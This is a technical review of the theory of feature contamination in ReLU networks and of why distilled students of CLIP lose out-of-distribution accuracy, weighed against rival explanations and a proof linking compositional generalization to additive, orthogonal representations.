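$$\sum_{j \in \text{core}} \mu_j \langle w_k, m_j\rangle = y \cdot \Theta(1), \qquad \sum_{j \in \text{background}} \mu_j \langle w_k, m_j\rangle = \tilde\Theta(1),$$

where $y$ is now the label of the class that the neuron responds to. A quantity is $\Theta(1)$ if it stays between two positive constants as $d_0$ grows. The tilde allows additional logarithmic factors. The sums are the average contributions of core and background features to the pre-activation.

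The argument relies on the asymmetry arriving early, so that the background weights have most of the training period to grow. This holds in the limit, but at the smallest dimension in the theorem, $d = d_0^{2.01}$, the ratio of the asymmetry's arrival time to the training time is about $d_0^{-0.005}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. With a million features, that ratio is still 0.93. The proof therefore gives little guidance about timing in networks of realistic size.

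Contamination is also self-limiting. If the background contribution grew larger than the core contribution, the neuron would start to fire on the other class again, and the corrective updates would resume. Zhang and colleagues assume fewer background features than core features, which keeps the neurons below that point.

The theorem covers only weight decay too weak to offset the growth. Stronger decay might not prevent contamination. In the two-picture example, weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both give a pre-activation of 0.5 for the coyote and leave the neuron off for the bobcat. The second vector has half the squared length, so weight decay, which penalizes squared length, favors the contaminated neuron.

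### From background weights to out-of-distribution loss

Two neurons are enough to show what happens when the background changes. Let $C$ be the total contribution of the core features, positive for coyotes and negative for bobcats, and let $B$ be the total contribution of the background. With one positive and one negative neuron, and output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, the network computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(C + B) - \text{ReLU}(-C + B).$$

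For a coyote with $C = 0.6$, the outputs are as follows.

| Background $B$ | Positive neuron | Negative neuron | Output | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 (training) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coyote's ears are the same in every row. At $B = -0.4$, the background cancels most of their effect on the positive neuron. At $B = -0.6$ and below, the neuron is off, so the ears have no effect on the output.

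Theorem 4.3 gives the corresponding result for the full network. After $m/(\eta d_0)$ steps, times a logarithmic factor, the expected hinge loss on data from the training distribution tends to zero, but the OOD risk is $\tilde\Theta(1)$.

A network can have a large hinge loss and still classify correctly. In the example, a bobcat with $C = -0.6$ gives the same outputs with the sign reversed, so at $B = -0.4$ the network classifies both animals correctly even though its loss is 0.8. At $-0.6$ and below, the outputs for both animals are zero, so a tiny offset in the readout would assign every picture to the same class and half of the answers would be wrong.

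In the theorem's own setting, the effect on labels could be even smaller. The background features are fewer by a factor of $\log d_0$, so their total contribution is also smaller by about that factor, which the tilde notation omits. With 1,000 features, $\log d_0$ is about 7. If all the other constants are 1 and a neuron's core features contribute 1, the background adds about 0.14 in training and subtracts about 0.14 at test. The neuron's pre-activation therefore falls by a quarter, from 1.14 to 0.86. If the training outputs were close to 1, this produces a hinge loss of about 0.25 but almost no errors.

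To prove the OOD half, Zhang and colleagues argue that reversing the backgrounds lowers the output by $\tilde\Theta(1)$ and infer the large risk directly from that. This inference holds only if the training outputs are not far above 1, since an output of 3 could fall to 2 without incurring any hinge loss. That condition is plausible, because the hinge loss has no gradient once an example's output passes 1, but they do not state it explicitly.

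### Linear networks and balanced classes

In Theorem 4.4, Zhang and colleagues replace each ReLU with the identity function and keep everything else the same. The size of every neuron's weight on every background feature is then at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, the same scale as its random starting value.

The cancellation in the linear case requires balanced classes. If 70 percent of the examples are coyotes, $\mathbb{E}[y\,z_j]$ is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so a positive linear neuron at first gains background weight almost as fast as the specialized ReLU neuron did with balanced classes. The weight grows because a network without bias terms can use the background, which is positive on average, to favor the more common class.

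In a ReLU network, imbalance makes background weights grow faster in coyote neurons than in bobcat neurons. With the same 70 percent share and firing rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the growth rates are 0.325 and 0.125. This difference can produce wrong labels when the background becomes stronger. Suppose the bobcat neuron in the two-neuron network has 40 percent of the coyote neuron's background weight, so that it computes $\text{ReLU}(-C + 0.4B)$. For a bobcat with $C = -0.6$, the network's output is −0.76 at the training background of $B = 0.4$, which is correct. At $B = 3$, the output is $2.4 - 1.8 = 0.6$, and the network misclassifies the bobcat as a coyote.

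With equal background weights, a stronger background does no harm, because both neurons fire, their background contributions cancel, and the output settles at $2C$. The theorem instead uses a reversal in the background's sign, which does harm a balanced network. The reversal doesn't have to be complete, since the loss was already 0.4 when the background contribution dropped to zero. But the OOD risk is a maximum over distributions, so a single harmful one makes it large, and the theorem does not establish that a typical new camera location would be harmful.

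### Backgrounds with a non-zero mean

A background weight grows in proportion to $\mu_j$, the feature's mean strength in training. If that mean were zero, the formula would give zero growth whatever the two firing rates were. A background feature that is independent of the label therefore does not always build up in this way.

The accumulated background weight is closely related to a bias. If the neuron had a trainable bias, its gradient would be the same expression with $z_j$ replaced by 1, or $\tfrac12(p_+ - p_-)$. At the firing rates used above, this is 0.45, twice the 0.225 for the weight on a background feature with mean 0.5. A feature that is positive in every picture acts like a noisy constant input, and when a neuron fires on one class, raising its pre-activation through any constant input can lower the loss.

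Adding an explicit bias term doesn't stop the background weights from raising the neuron's average pre-activation. With 32 background features of mean 0.5, one step of SGD raises it by $32 \times 0.5 \times 0.225 = 3.6$ units through the background weights and by 0.45 units through the bias, so the bias supplies only a ninth of the total increase.

Centering the inputs might be more effective. In this data model, the core features average to zero because the labels are balanced, so the mean of all training inputs is $\sum_{\text{background}} \mu_j m_j$. Subtracting this mean from every input sets the mean of each background feature to zero, without requiring knowledge of which features are background. The leading term of the contamination gradient then disappears. Zhang and colleagues do not report a simulation with centered inputs.

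*On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (Hajjar and Chizat, 2022) gives further theoretical support for this inference. The paper studies infinitely wide ReLU networks without bias terms. It assumes that inputs are symmetric about zero and that the target is an odd function, so flipping an input's sign flips the sign of the correct answer. It proves that the network then stays odd throughout training. Since $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, an odd network of this kind is a linear predictor. Data from the contamination model would have the required symmetry after centering if the background strengths were distributed symmetrically around their means, as uniform strengths are. The ReLU neurons should then update as linear neurons do, and the background should cancel.

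The match is not exact, because Hajjar and Chizat train both layers and let the width go to infinity. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) covers a setting closer to that of Zhang and colleagues, since training changes only the first layer. When the inputs are symmetric about zero, a two-layer ReLU network at first learns much like a linear model. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) concerns the end of training. Its networks use Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. If every training input also appears with its sign and label reversed, and a linear classifier can separate the classes, these networks converge in direction to a linear classifier.

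Raw image features always have a non-zero mean, since pixel values cannot be negative. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) notes that the dot product of any two grayscale images is therefore non-negative, whatever their labels. Its theory requires images from different classes to have negative dot products, which was approximately true only after preprocessing. Preprocessing affects only the first layer's inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the second layer's inputs have positive means again unless the network re-centers them. The assumption of non-zero means is thus more realistic for the hidden layers of a deep network than for the first layer, the only one the feature contamination theorem covers.

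### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues simulated the model with 32 core and 32 background features in 256 dimensions, using a network of 256 neurons. They drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1 in training, but drew the background strengths uniformly between −1 and 0 at test. They trained the network with SGD on batches of 1,000 examples, with a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.001.

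The loss on training-like data quickly approached zero, while the OOD loss stayed high. Weights on both core and background features grew during training. Each of ten randomly chosen neurons ended up with a positive average pre-activation on at most one class. In a linear network trained on the same task, the background weights did not accumulate and both losses became small.

The simulation's settings are some way outside the theorem's conditions. It has 256 dimensions, far fewer than the square of its 64 features (4,096), and it has as many background features as core features. The effect still appears, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the asymptotic conditions. Having equal numbers of core and background features should also make the effect much stronger. If each core weight grows by 0.25 and each background weight by 0.225, the 32 core features add 4 units to a neuron's average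 pre-activation and the 32 background features add 3.6. Reversing the background lowers the total from 7.6 to 0.4, a fall of 95 percent, compared with a quarter in the earlier example with 1,000 features.

In a regression version, the network was trained to output the strengths of all 32 core features instead of a label. This target contains no background information, and a network that reproduced it on new data would have an ideal representation for the task. The ReLU network still accumulated weight on the background features and had a large OOD loss, while the linear network again did not accumulate this weight. Contamination therefore does not require a binary label or the hinge loss. Zhang and colleagues designed this version to mirror their experiments on real images, in which one network learns to copy another's representations.

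Another set of simulations relaxed several assumptions at once. Both layers had trainable weights and biases, and the optimizer was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The activation function was ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), sigmoid or tanh. The core features of the two classes came from balls of radius 1 and radius 2, instead of having signs determined by the label, so no linear classifier could separate them. With all four activation functions, background weights built up and the OOD loss was large.

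The tanh result is the least expected, because tanh has no flat half that would switch off one class. The likely explanation is that the network uses background features as offsets, which the task requires. Without offsets, a tanh network's output would change sign whenever the core features did, but a point's distance from the center stays the same when its sign changes. Trainable biases can supply offsets, and so can background features with a positive mean. If this is right, the tanh simulation supports the background's role as a makeshift bias more than it supports activation asymmetry. Repeating the simulation with centered backgrounds would help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues present all these results as curves, but do not report how much the size of the effect differed between activation functions.

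### Strict and loose senses of contamination

Strictly, feature contamination is the process that the theorems describe. Zhang and colleagues also write more loosely of nonlinearly coupled learned features, especially in their conjecture that pre-training on diverse data makes features more linear. That looser description also covers many kinds of nonlinear mixing that arise in other ways.

Feature contamination occurs even when a layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own. The simulated network, for instance, had 256 neurons for 64 features. This differs from superposition, in which neurons respond to several features because a layer has fewer neurons than features.

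Memorization can also make a network depend on features unrelated to its task. *How Spurious Features are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) analyzes this effect in models that fit a linear readout to fixed nonlinear features. In their theory, the effect depends partly on how much the trained model changes when one training example is removed. When training uses a fresh batch at every step, no single example has that kind of influence, so contamination must have another cause.

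*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes synthetic tasks with two features that both predict the label, one more reliable and the other easier for a model to pick up. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward the easier feature, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to create one. Nonlinearity therefore seems to matter for shortcut learning as well as for contamination, although contamination involves features that don't help tell the classes apart.

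The strict and loose senses also lead to different measurements. In the hidden layer of the balanced two-neuron network, with $C = \pm 0.6$ and training backgrounds of $B = 0.2$ and $B = 0.4$, coyotes have the representations $(0.8, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and bobcats have $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. These four points have an additivity score $R^2$ of 0.99. The average step from bobcat to coyote is perpendicular to the average step from a weak to a strong background. The direction from bobcat to coyote is the same against both backgrounds, so the abstraction score for the animal is 1.

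By those measures the representation looks almost ideally linear, yet both neurons carry as much weight on the background as the theory predicts for specialized neurons. The abstraction score for the background does reveal the problem. It is 0, because strengthening the background moves coyotes along the first coordinate and bobcats along the second. If $B$ falls to −0.6 or below, both animals have the representation $(0, 0)$, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart.

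## Evidence for contamination in deep networks, and rival explanations

The feature contamination theorem covers a two-layer network trained on synthetic data. To connect it with practice, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on deep image classifiers. In the main experiment, a network learned to copy the representations of a more robust network but still did much worse than the network it copied on unfamiliar images. Contamination could explain this, but so could several other hypotheses, and the experiments so far do not distinguish between them.

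### Copying a robust teacher

In most of these tests, the network to copy (the teacher) was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP loses much less accuracy on unusual pictures than classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million labeled pictures. Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher and initialized a student network with the same architecture and random weights. They trained the student to minimize the squared distance between its final representation of each ImageNet picture and the teacher's. They then trained a linear probe on each network with the ImageNet labels and tested both probes on familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

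Many proposed remedies for OOD failure change the training objective in the hope of getting a better representation. This experiment instead gives the student a representation that already works.

The first teacher was CLIP-RN50, a 50-layer convolutional ResNet. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the teacher's probe was 70.37 percent accurate and the student's 69.85 percent. On five OOD test sets, the teacher averaged 39.42 percent and the student 31.63 percent. The table gives all the results, and each gap is the teacher's score minus the student's.

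| Data | Teacher | ID, teacher / student | OOD, teacher / student | ID gap | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50 | 70.37 / 69.85 | 39.42 / 31.63 | 0.52 | 7.79 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN101 | 72.33 / 72.28 | 45.27 / 35.18 | 0.05 | 10.09 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50x4 | 76.18 / 76.25 | 51.45 / 41.40 | −0.07 | 10.05 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50x16 | 80.24 / 79.65 | 60.61 / 48.26 | 0.59 | 12.35 |
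| ImageNet | CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 79.40 / 73.58 | 57.59 / 37.14 | 5.82 | 20.45 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 98.22 / 98.28 | 92.88 / 89.83 | −0.06 | 3.05 |
| DomainNet (tested on sketches) | CLIP-RN50 | 87.02 / 77.91 | 82.58 / 64.78 | 9.11 | 17.80 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | 49.30 / 32.32 | 32.46 / 13.83 | 16.98 | 18.63 |

All scores are accuracies except those for iWildCam, which are macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of per-species scores that penalize both missed animals and false alarms.

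The comparison is cleanest for the four CLIP ResNets on ImageNet and for Camelyon17, where teacher and student are within 0.6 points of each other on familiar data. In the other three rows, the student is also clearly worse on familiar data, so part of its OOD gap reflects its generally weaker performance. On iWildCam, the gap widens by less than two points on new cameras, but scores are also lower there, so the gap is proportionally larger.

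Among the distilled ResNets, each additional point of ID accuracy goes with about 1.7 points of OOD accuracy. If the same rate holds for the ViT-B/16 student, a vision transformer, its ID gap of 5.8 points would account for roughly 10 of the 20 points it loses out of distribution.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, copying did improve effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds that of standard models with the same ID accuracy. On the ImageNet test sets, the students closed about half the gap between standard models and the students' teachers.

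Equal probe accuracy also does not prove that a student reproduced its teacher's representation. CLIP's captions describe much that ImageNet's labels leave out, and a student could miss some of that information without losing any ID accuracy. Measuring the remaining distance between the two representations on both ID and OOD images would show more directly how closely the student matches its teacher.

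### Signs of contamination inside trained networks

If contamination causes the OOD gap, the student's neurons should respond selectively to some classes, carry weight on background features, and activate less when the background changes. Zhang and colleagues looked for all three effects.

After training, units fired often for a few ImageNet classes and almost never for most others. But in the later blocks of the ResNet and in every block of the transformer, this asymmetry was already present at random initialization. Finding it in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training went as the theorem describes, though its presence at initialization doesn't contradict the theory, since contamination needs asymmetry but not any particular cause of it. The activation rates are also averages over all the channels in a layer. In the theorem, different neurons specialize in different classes,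 so the average could be the same for every class even if each neuron were highly selective.

Their neuron selectivity score is closer to the mechanism. It compares a neuron's average activation for its strongest class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average over all classes, $\mu$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu}{|\mu_{\max}| + |\mu| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one with $\mu_{\max} = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$ scores 0.82. Distilled networks scored considerably higher than random ones, and their scores dropped on OOD pictures. However, any network that recognizes objects will have more selective neurons than a random one. The drop fits the idea that an unfamiliar background lowers a neuron's activation, but it would also occur if the network simply failed to recognize the object. A comparison with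 the teacher would be more informative than one with a random network, because the teacher is also selective but more robust.

Grad-CAM heatmaps show which parts of a picture contribute most to a class score. For the student of CLIP-RN50, the object dominated the heatmap in familiar pictures and faded in unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gradually changed a picture's style by computer. They describe this as changing only the background features, which is doubtful because it also changes the object's texture, and image classifiers often rely heavily on texture. The fading could therefore come from the loss of a core feature rather than from a background feature suppressing the network's response to it.

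The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border to the training pictures, shrank them back to their original size and trained a 32-layer ResNet on them. The border is unrelated to the label, and a linear operation on the pixels could remove it. Visualizations of the features in the 31st layer differed visibly in color from those of a network trained on the original pictures. The irrelevant color had therefore affected features deep in the network, as the theory predicts.

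The border is red in every picture, so it acts like the noisy constant input discussed earlier, but without the noise. The experiment did not test accuracy with a border of another color, so it does not show whether this does any harm. The network was also not a standard one, because it was trained on deliberately perturbed pictures (adversarial training) to make its features easier to visualize.

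CLIP-RN50 had more active neurons in its first residual block than its student, even on familiar pictures where the two were about equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the teacher assigns different features to different neurons. The difference could also mean that a network trained on captions has more features to represent.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or direct criticism of the contamination result. *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (2024) provides some independent support. It studies networks that start from random weights and adjust them while solving a reasoning problem. The researchers expected the encoder's output neuron to become less correlated with irrelevant features, such as color or size. Instead, its correlation with them rose on average, though by less than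 its correlation with the predictive feature. This is consistent with contamination, but the correlations don't show whether activation asymmetry caused the rise.

### Pictures the student never saw

There is a simpler explanation for the distillation gap. Copying a teacher on a limited set of pictures does not determine what the student will do on other pictures. Suppose the teacher outputs $C$, the total contribution of the core features, and the background $B$ is positive in every training picture. A student that computes

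$$C + \max\{0, -B\}$$

matches the teacher perfectly in training and goes wrong as soon as $B$ is negative. The neuron responsible was off throughout training, so its weights received no updates from the data. Contamination builds up only in neurons that fire, so it cannot have caused this error.

This is the extrapolation problem that Aguilar and colleagues describe. In their account, OOD behavior depends on choices of input features, label encoding and model class that can have almost no effect on ID performance.

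Contamination is compatible with the limited-data explanation. Limited data explain why a student can fail, and contamination is a hypothesis about which of the many matching functions SGD will find. In the regression simulation described earlier, a ReLU network and a linear network had equally limited data, but only the ReLU network failed, so limited data alone cannot explain the difference. The ImageNet experiment lacks this control because a linear network could not match CLIP's representations.

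If missing training pictures are the problem, adding varied ones should help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), using a large CLIP teacher and a smaller transformer student. They trained the student to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. To make new training pictures, they altered ImageNet pictures to increase the teacher's error, passed them through an image generator, and kept those the teacher still classified correctly.

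| Training | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 |
| Student, ImageNet pictures only | 78.6 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
| Student, generated pictures added | 79.6 | 65.1 | 46.1 |

The generated pictures closed about 40 percent of the gap on both renditions (paintings, cartoons and other depictions) and sketches. When Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of generated pictures without the teacher, accuracy on renditions was only 51.7 percent. The teacher's outputs on the new pictures therefore mattered, as expected if ImageNet alone does not fully determine the student's behavior. But contamination would also do less harm after training on more varied pictures, because fewer test backgrounds would fall outside the training range.

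The loss function also matters. When Zhou and colleagues distilled with ImageNet pictures only, changing the distillation loss lowered accuracy on renditions from 51.5 to 40.8 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 2 points. *CLIP-RD* (2026) reports that a loss based on relations between examples improved students by 1.1 to 2.0 points on variants of ImageNet. Some of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the squared distance they used.

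Another possibility is that the teacher looks robust only because its training data included pictures like those in the OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues rejected this, citing a study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. Some of the same researchers later undercut that argument in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which found that at least 6.4 percent of the pictures in the filtered training set were still renditions. The filter had removed near-copies of the test pictures but left millions of other drawings and paintings.

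They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural photographs and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of web pictures. After they removed misfiled pictures from the test sets, the photograph-only model was 17.8 percent accurate on renditions and the mixed model 39.6 percent. On natural photographs, the photograph-only model was slightly better, at 39.7 against 37.0 percent. Replacing 13 million of its photographs with renditions raised its rendition accuracy to 40.8 percent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the presence of test-like styles in the training data "domain contamination", which is unrelated to feature contamination.

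The student's losses on each test set partly fit this finding. The table shows the gap between teacher and student, averaged over the four CLIP ResNets.

| Test set | Contents | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected like the original ones | 1.1 |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies | 13.5 |
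| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 15.8 |

The teachers had seen renditions in training and the students had seen very few, so large gaps on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are unsurprising. The gap on ImageNet-A is partly due to selection, since the dataset keeps only pictures that an ImageNet-trained network gets wrong. The gap on ObjectNet is the hardest to explain by exposure to renditions, because the photograph-only CLIP was as robust on natural test sets as CLIP trained on mixed pictures. The teachers may still have seen a wider range of photographs than ImageNet contains. But if contamination does contribute substantially to the students' failures, ObjectNet is a better place to look for it than the sketches.

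### Spurious correlations in the copied representation

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's representations may contain spurious correlations with the label. They argue that these correlations should affect the teacher's and the student's probes similarly, and so cannot explain why the student does worse.

That argument covers correlations between the representation and the label, but not correlations between parts of a picture and the representation. Suppose one coordinate of the teacher's representation responds to the shape of a cow. If most cows in ImageNet stand on grass, the student can partly predict that coordinate from the grass. The teacher, trained on far more varied pictures, may rely less on grass. Given a picture of a cow without grass, the student would then get the coordinate wrong, even though the target contained no shortcut. Backgrounds in ImageNet are not balanced,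 so the experiment does not rule this out.

One might expect the student to ignore the grass if the cow's shape is enough to predict the coordinate exactly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show why this need not happen. They study linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights, similar to the weight decay in the distillation experiment. In a simple case with one core feature and one background feature, both with variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$, the target is the core feature itself. With unlimited data, the weight on the background is

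$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the regression puts a weight of 0.25 on the background and 0.53 on the core feature. Spreading the weight over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. The background weight is zero if either $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ is zero, so this model has spurious reliance but no feature contamination.

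Bombari and Mondelli measure spurious reliance by replacing an input's core feature with one from an unrelated example, keeping the background, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This measure cannot detect feature contamination. If the background is independent of the original core feature and label, the output after the swap is also independent of that label, so the covariance is zero however much the background affects the output. A network could therefore have zero covariance and still fail when the background moves outside its training range.

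### How a shortcut can suppress a harder feature

*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) shows theoretically that standard training learns core features as well as spurious ones, and learns the spurious ones faster when their correlation with the label is stronger. The paper also finds that objectives designed for OOD generalization rarely add new features, so their success depends on how well standard training has already learned the core ones.

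*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can almost stop a network from learning the correct rule. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone is informative about the label. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, where it has the opposite sign. A network that learns XOR is therefore always right, while one that uses $x_3$ is right on most examples.

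They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with SGD, using a fresh batch at each step. At first, the weights on $x_3$ and on the XOR directions both grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the additional push on $x_3$ is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon classifies the majority correctly by a wide margin, so those examples have almost no loss and contribute almost nothing to further updates. The XOR weights then nearly stop growing. As $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the exceptions, even with enough data for a network to learn XOR if $x_3$ were uninformative.

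The proof requires exceptions to become very rare, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. With a constant share of exceptions, their errors eventually stop the growth of the $x_3$ weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze this case for a single idealized neuron, in which the typical margin settles at

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and the XOR weight then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10 percent to 1 percent makes it take nearly five times as long to overtake the $x_3$ weight. In simulations of a full network with 100 dimensions and 10 neurons, the network did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some neurons learned XOR while others kept $x_3$.

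This result concerns spurious correlation, not contamination. The early growth of the $x_3$ weight is proportional to $\tfrac12 - \lambda$, so it is zero when $x_3$ is unrelated to the label. Feature contamination would not occur then either, because $x_3$ would average zero. In these simulations, the shortcut and the correct rule end up in separate neurons, so a new readout could drop the shortcut and keep the rule. But a contaminated neuron contains both kinds of feature, so dropping it would also lose the core feature.

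### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn simple features when several could solve a task, which is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the result as a minimal set of features. Contamination seems to be the opposite, since the network learns features the task does not require. The two can coexist, because simplicity bias concerns the choice among features that predict the label, while contamination concerns features that do not. Simplicity bias could explain the distillation gap only if some simple feature, such as the grass behind the cow, predicted the teacher's representation on ImageNet but not elsewhere. It would then be a reason why the student uses a spurious correlation, not a separate explanation.

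A more direct test is whether training strengthens or weakens features unrelated to the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures in which shape, texture and color varied independently. They trained two kinds of convolutional network to classify one of these features, then measured how well linear probes could recover the others. Probes for the irrelevant features did better than chance but worse than on an untrained network, so training had partly suppressed those features.

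The probe results may be compatible with contamination, even though contamination says that irrelevant features build up. A probe measures whether someone can recover a particular feature from a whole layer, not how much the feature affects each neuron. In the contamination theorem, the weights on background features grow in proportion to the features' average strengths, so every specialized neuron adds up the backgrounds in roughly the same proportions. The layer then carries a strong signal about their total and a weaker one about any single feature. This would also reconcile the probe results with the reasoning experiments described above, where one output neuron became more correlated with irrelevant features. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require measuring weights and probe accuracy in the same network.

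### Superposition

In superposition, features share neurons, so an unfamiliar background could interfere with the response to an object, much as in contamination. Adding neurons should reduce that interference but not contamination, which also occurred in simulations with more neurons than features. The number of features in CLIP and its students is unknown, so the distillation experiment cannot rule out superposition.

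Some evidence counts against a simple link between crowded representations and poor robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared models that are robust to shifts from ImageNet with models that are not. Some of the less robust models also encoded many concepts, and the number varied with the type of training text. The count was therefore not a reliable sign of robustness in either direction. It also does not measure how much the concepts interfere with one another, which is what would matter for both superposition and contamination.

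## The argument that new combinations require additive, orthogonal features

Contamination hurts generalization when a background takes a value that training never covered. New combinations of familiar values pose a different problem. Uselis and colleagues offer a proof that, under their assumptions, linear probes can generalize reliably from some combinations of concepts to all the others only if the representation is additive and different concepts have orthogonal directions. Much of this conclusion depends on one very demanding assumption.

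### A grid, a fixed encoder and a linear readout

Uselis and colleagues describe each picture by $k$ concepts, such as the species, the ground and the lighting. In the proof, every concept has two values, 0 and 1, so the grid of possible combinations has $2^k$ cells. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, maps each combination $c$ to a single point $z_c$. It is fixed and has already assigned a point to every combination, including those missing from the readout's training data.

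The readout has one linear probe for each concept. The probe for concept $i$ computes the score $h_i(z) = w_i^\top z + b_i$ and outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent trains it on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is $\log(1 + e^{-y h})$, where $h$ is the score and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

The readout trains on part of the grid but must work on all of it. A separate rule defines which parts are valid training sets. The requirements below apply to every valid set, not just the one collected.

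### Divisibility, transferability and stability

Divisibility means that for every combination of concept values, there is a region of the representation space where the probes together give that combination. This is impossible for three binary concepts in a two-dimensional representation, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions and there are eight combinations.

Transferability means that a readout trained on any valid set classifies all $2^k$ combinations correctly. Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately to make explicit how much capacity the readout needs.

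Stability means that readouts trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to the concept values in every picture. For example, retraining the species probe on another valid set of pictures should not change the probability it assigns to "coyote" for a given picture.

The argument requires stability as well as accuracy because accuracy alone constrains the geometry very little. A representation can move anywhere within the region for its combination without changing any probe's output. Uselis and colleagues construct examples where linear probes are perfectly accurate but the additivity score $R^2$ is as low as 0.32.

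### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 states that if all three requirements hold, the points $z_c$ must have both linear factorization and cross-concept orthogonality, exactly as defined earlier. The proposition holds under either of two rules for valid training sets:

- Every set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations is valid, which is one more than half the grid.
- Every set of $k + 1$ combinations is valid if it consists of one central combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept.

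With ten concepts, a training set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the large-set rule and 11 under the small-set rule. With two concepts, the two rules are the same, and any three of the four combinations form a valid set.

### A worked example with four points

Suppose the encoder maps two binary concepts to the plane, with 10 meaning that the first concept is 1 and the second is 0. It puts 00, 10, 01 and 11 at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. This is the earlier parallelogram $h = (s + c,\; c)$, moved and halved in size. It is additive because changing the first concept from 0 to 1 always adds $(1,0)$ and changing the second from 0 to 1 always adds $(1,1)$, but these steps meet at 45 degrees, so they are not orthogonal.

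A max-margin probe for the first concept, trained on three of the points, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. If 01 is missing, the training points are $(0,0)$ for value 0, and $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ for value 1. The closest pair with different values is $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so the boundary runs halfway between them and the probe predicts 1 when $x > 0.5$. The missing point has value 0 but lies at $x = 1$, so the probe misclassifies it.

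If the encoder instead uses a rectangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, in the same order, the result is the same whichever point is missing.

| Missing from training | Parallelogram: probe answers 1 when | Missing point | Rectangle: probe answers 1 when | Missing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | $x - y > 0.5$ | right | $x > 0.5$ | right |
| 10 | $x > 1.5$ | wrong | $x > 0.5$ | right |
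| 01 | $x > 0.5$ | wrong | $x > 0.5$ | right |
| 11 | $x - y > 0.5$ | right | $x > 0.5$ | right |

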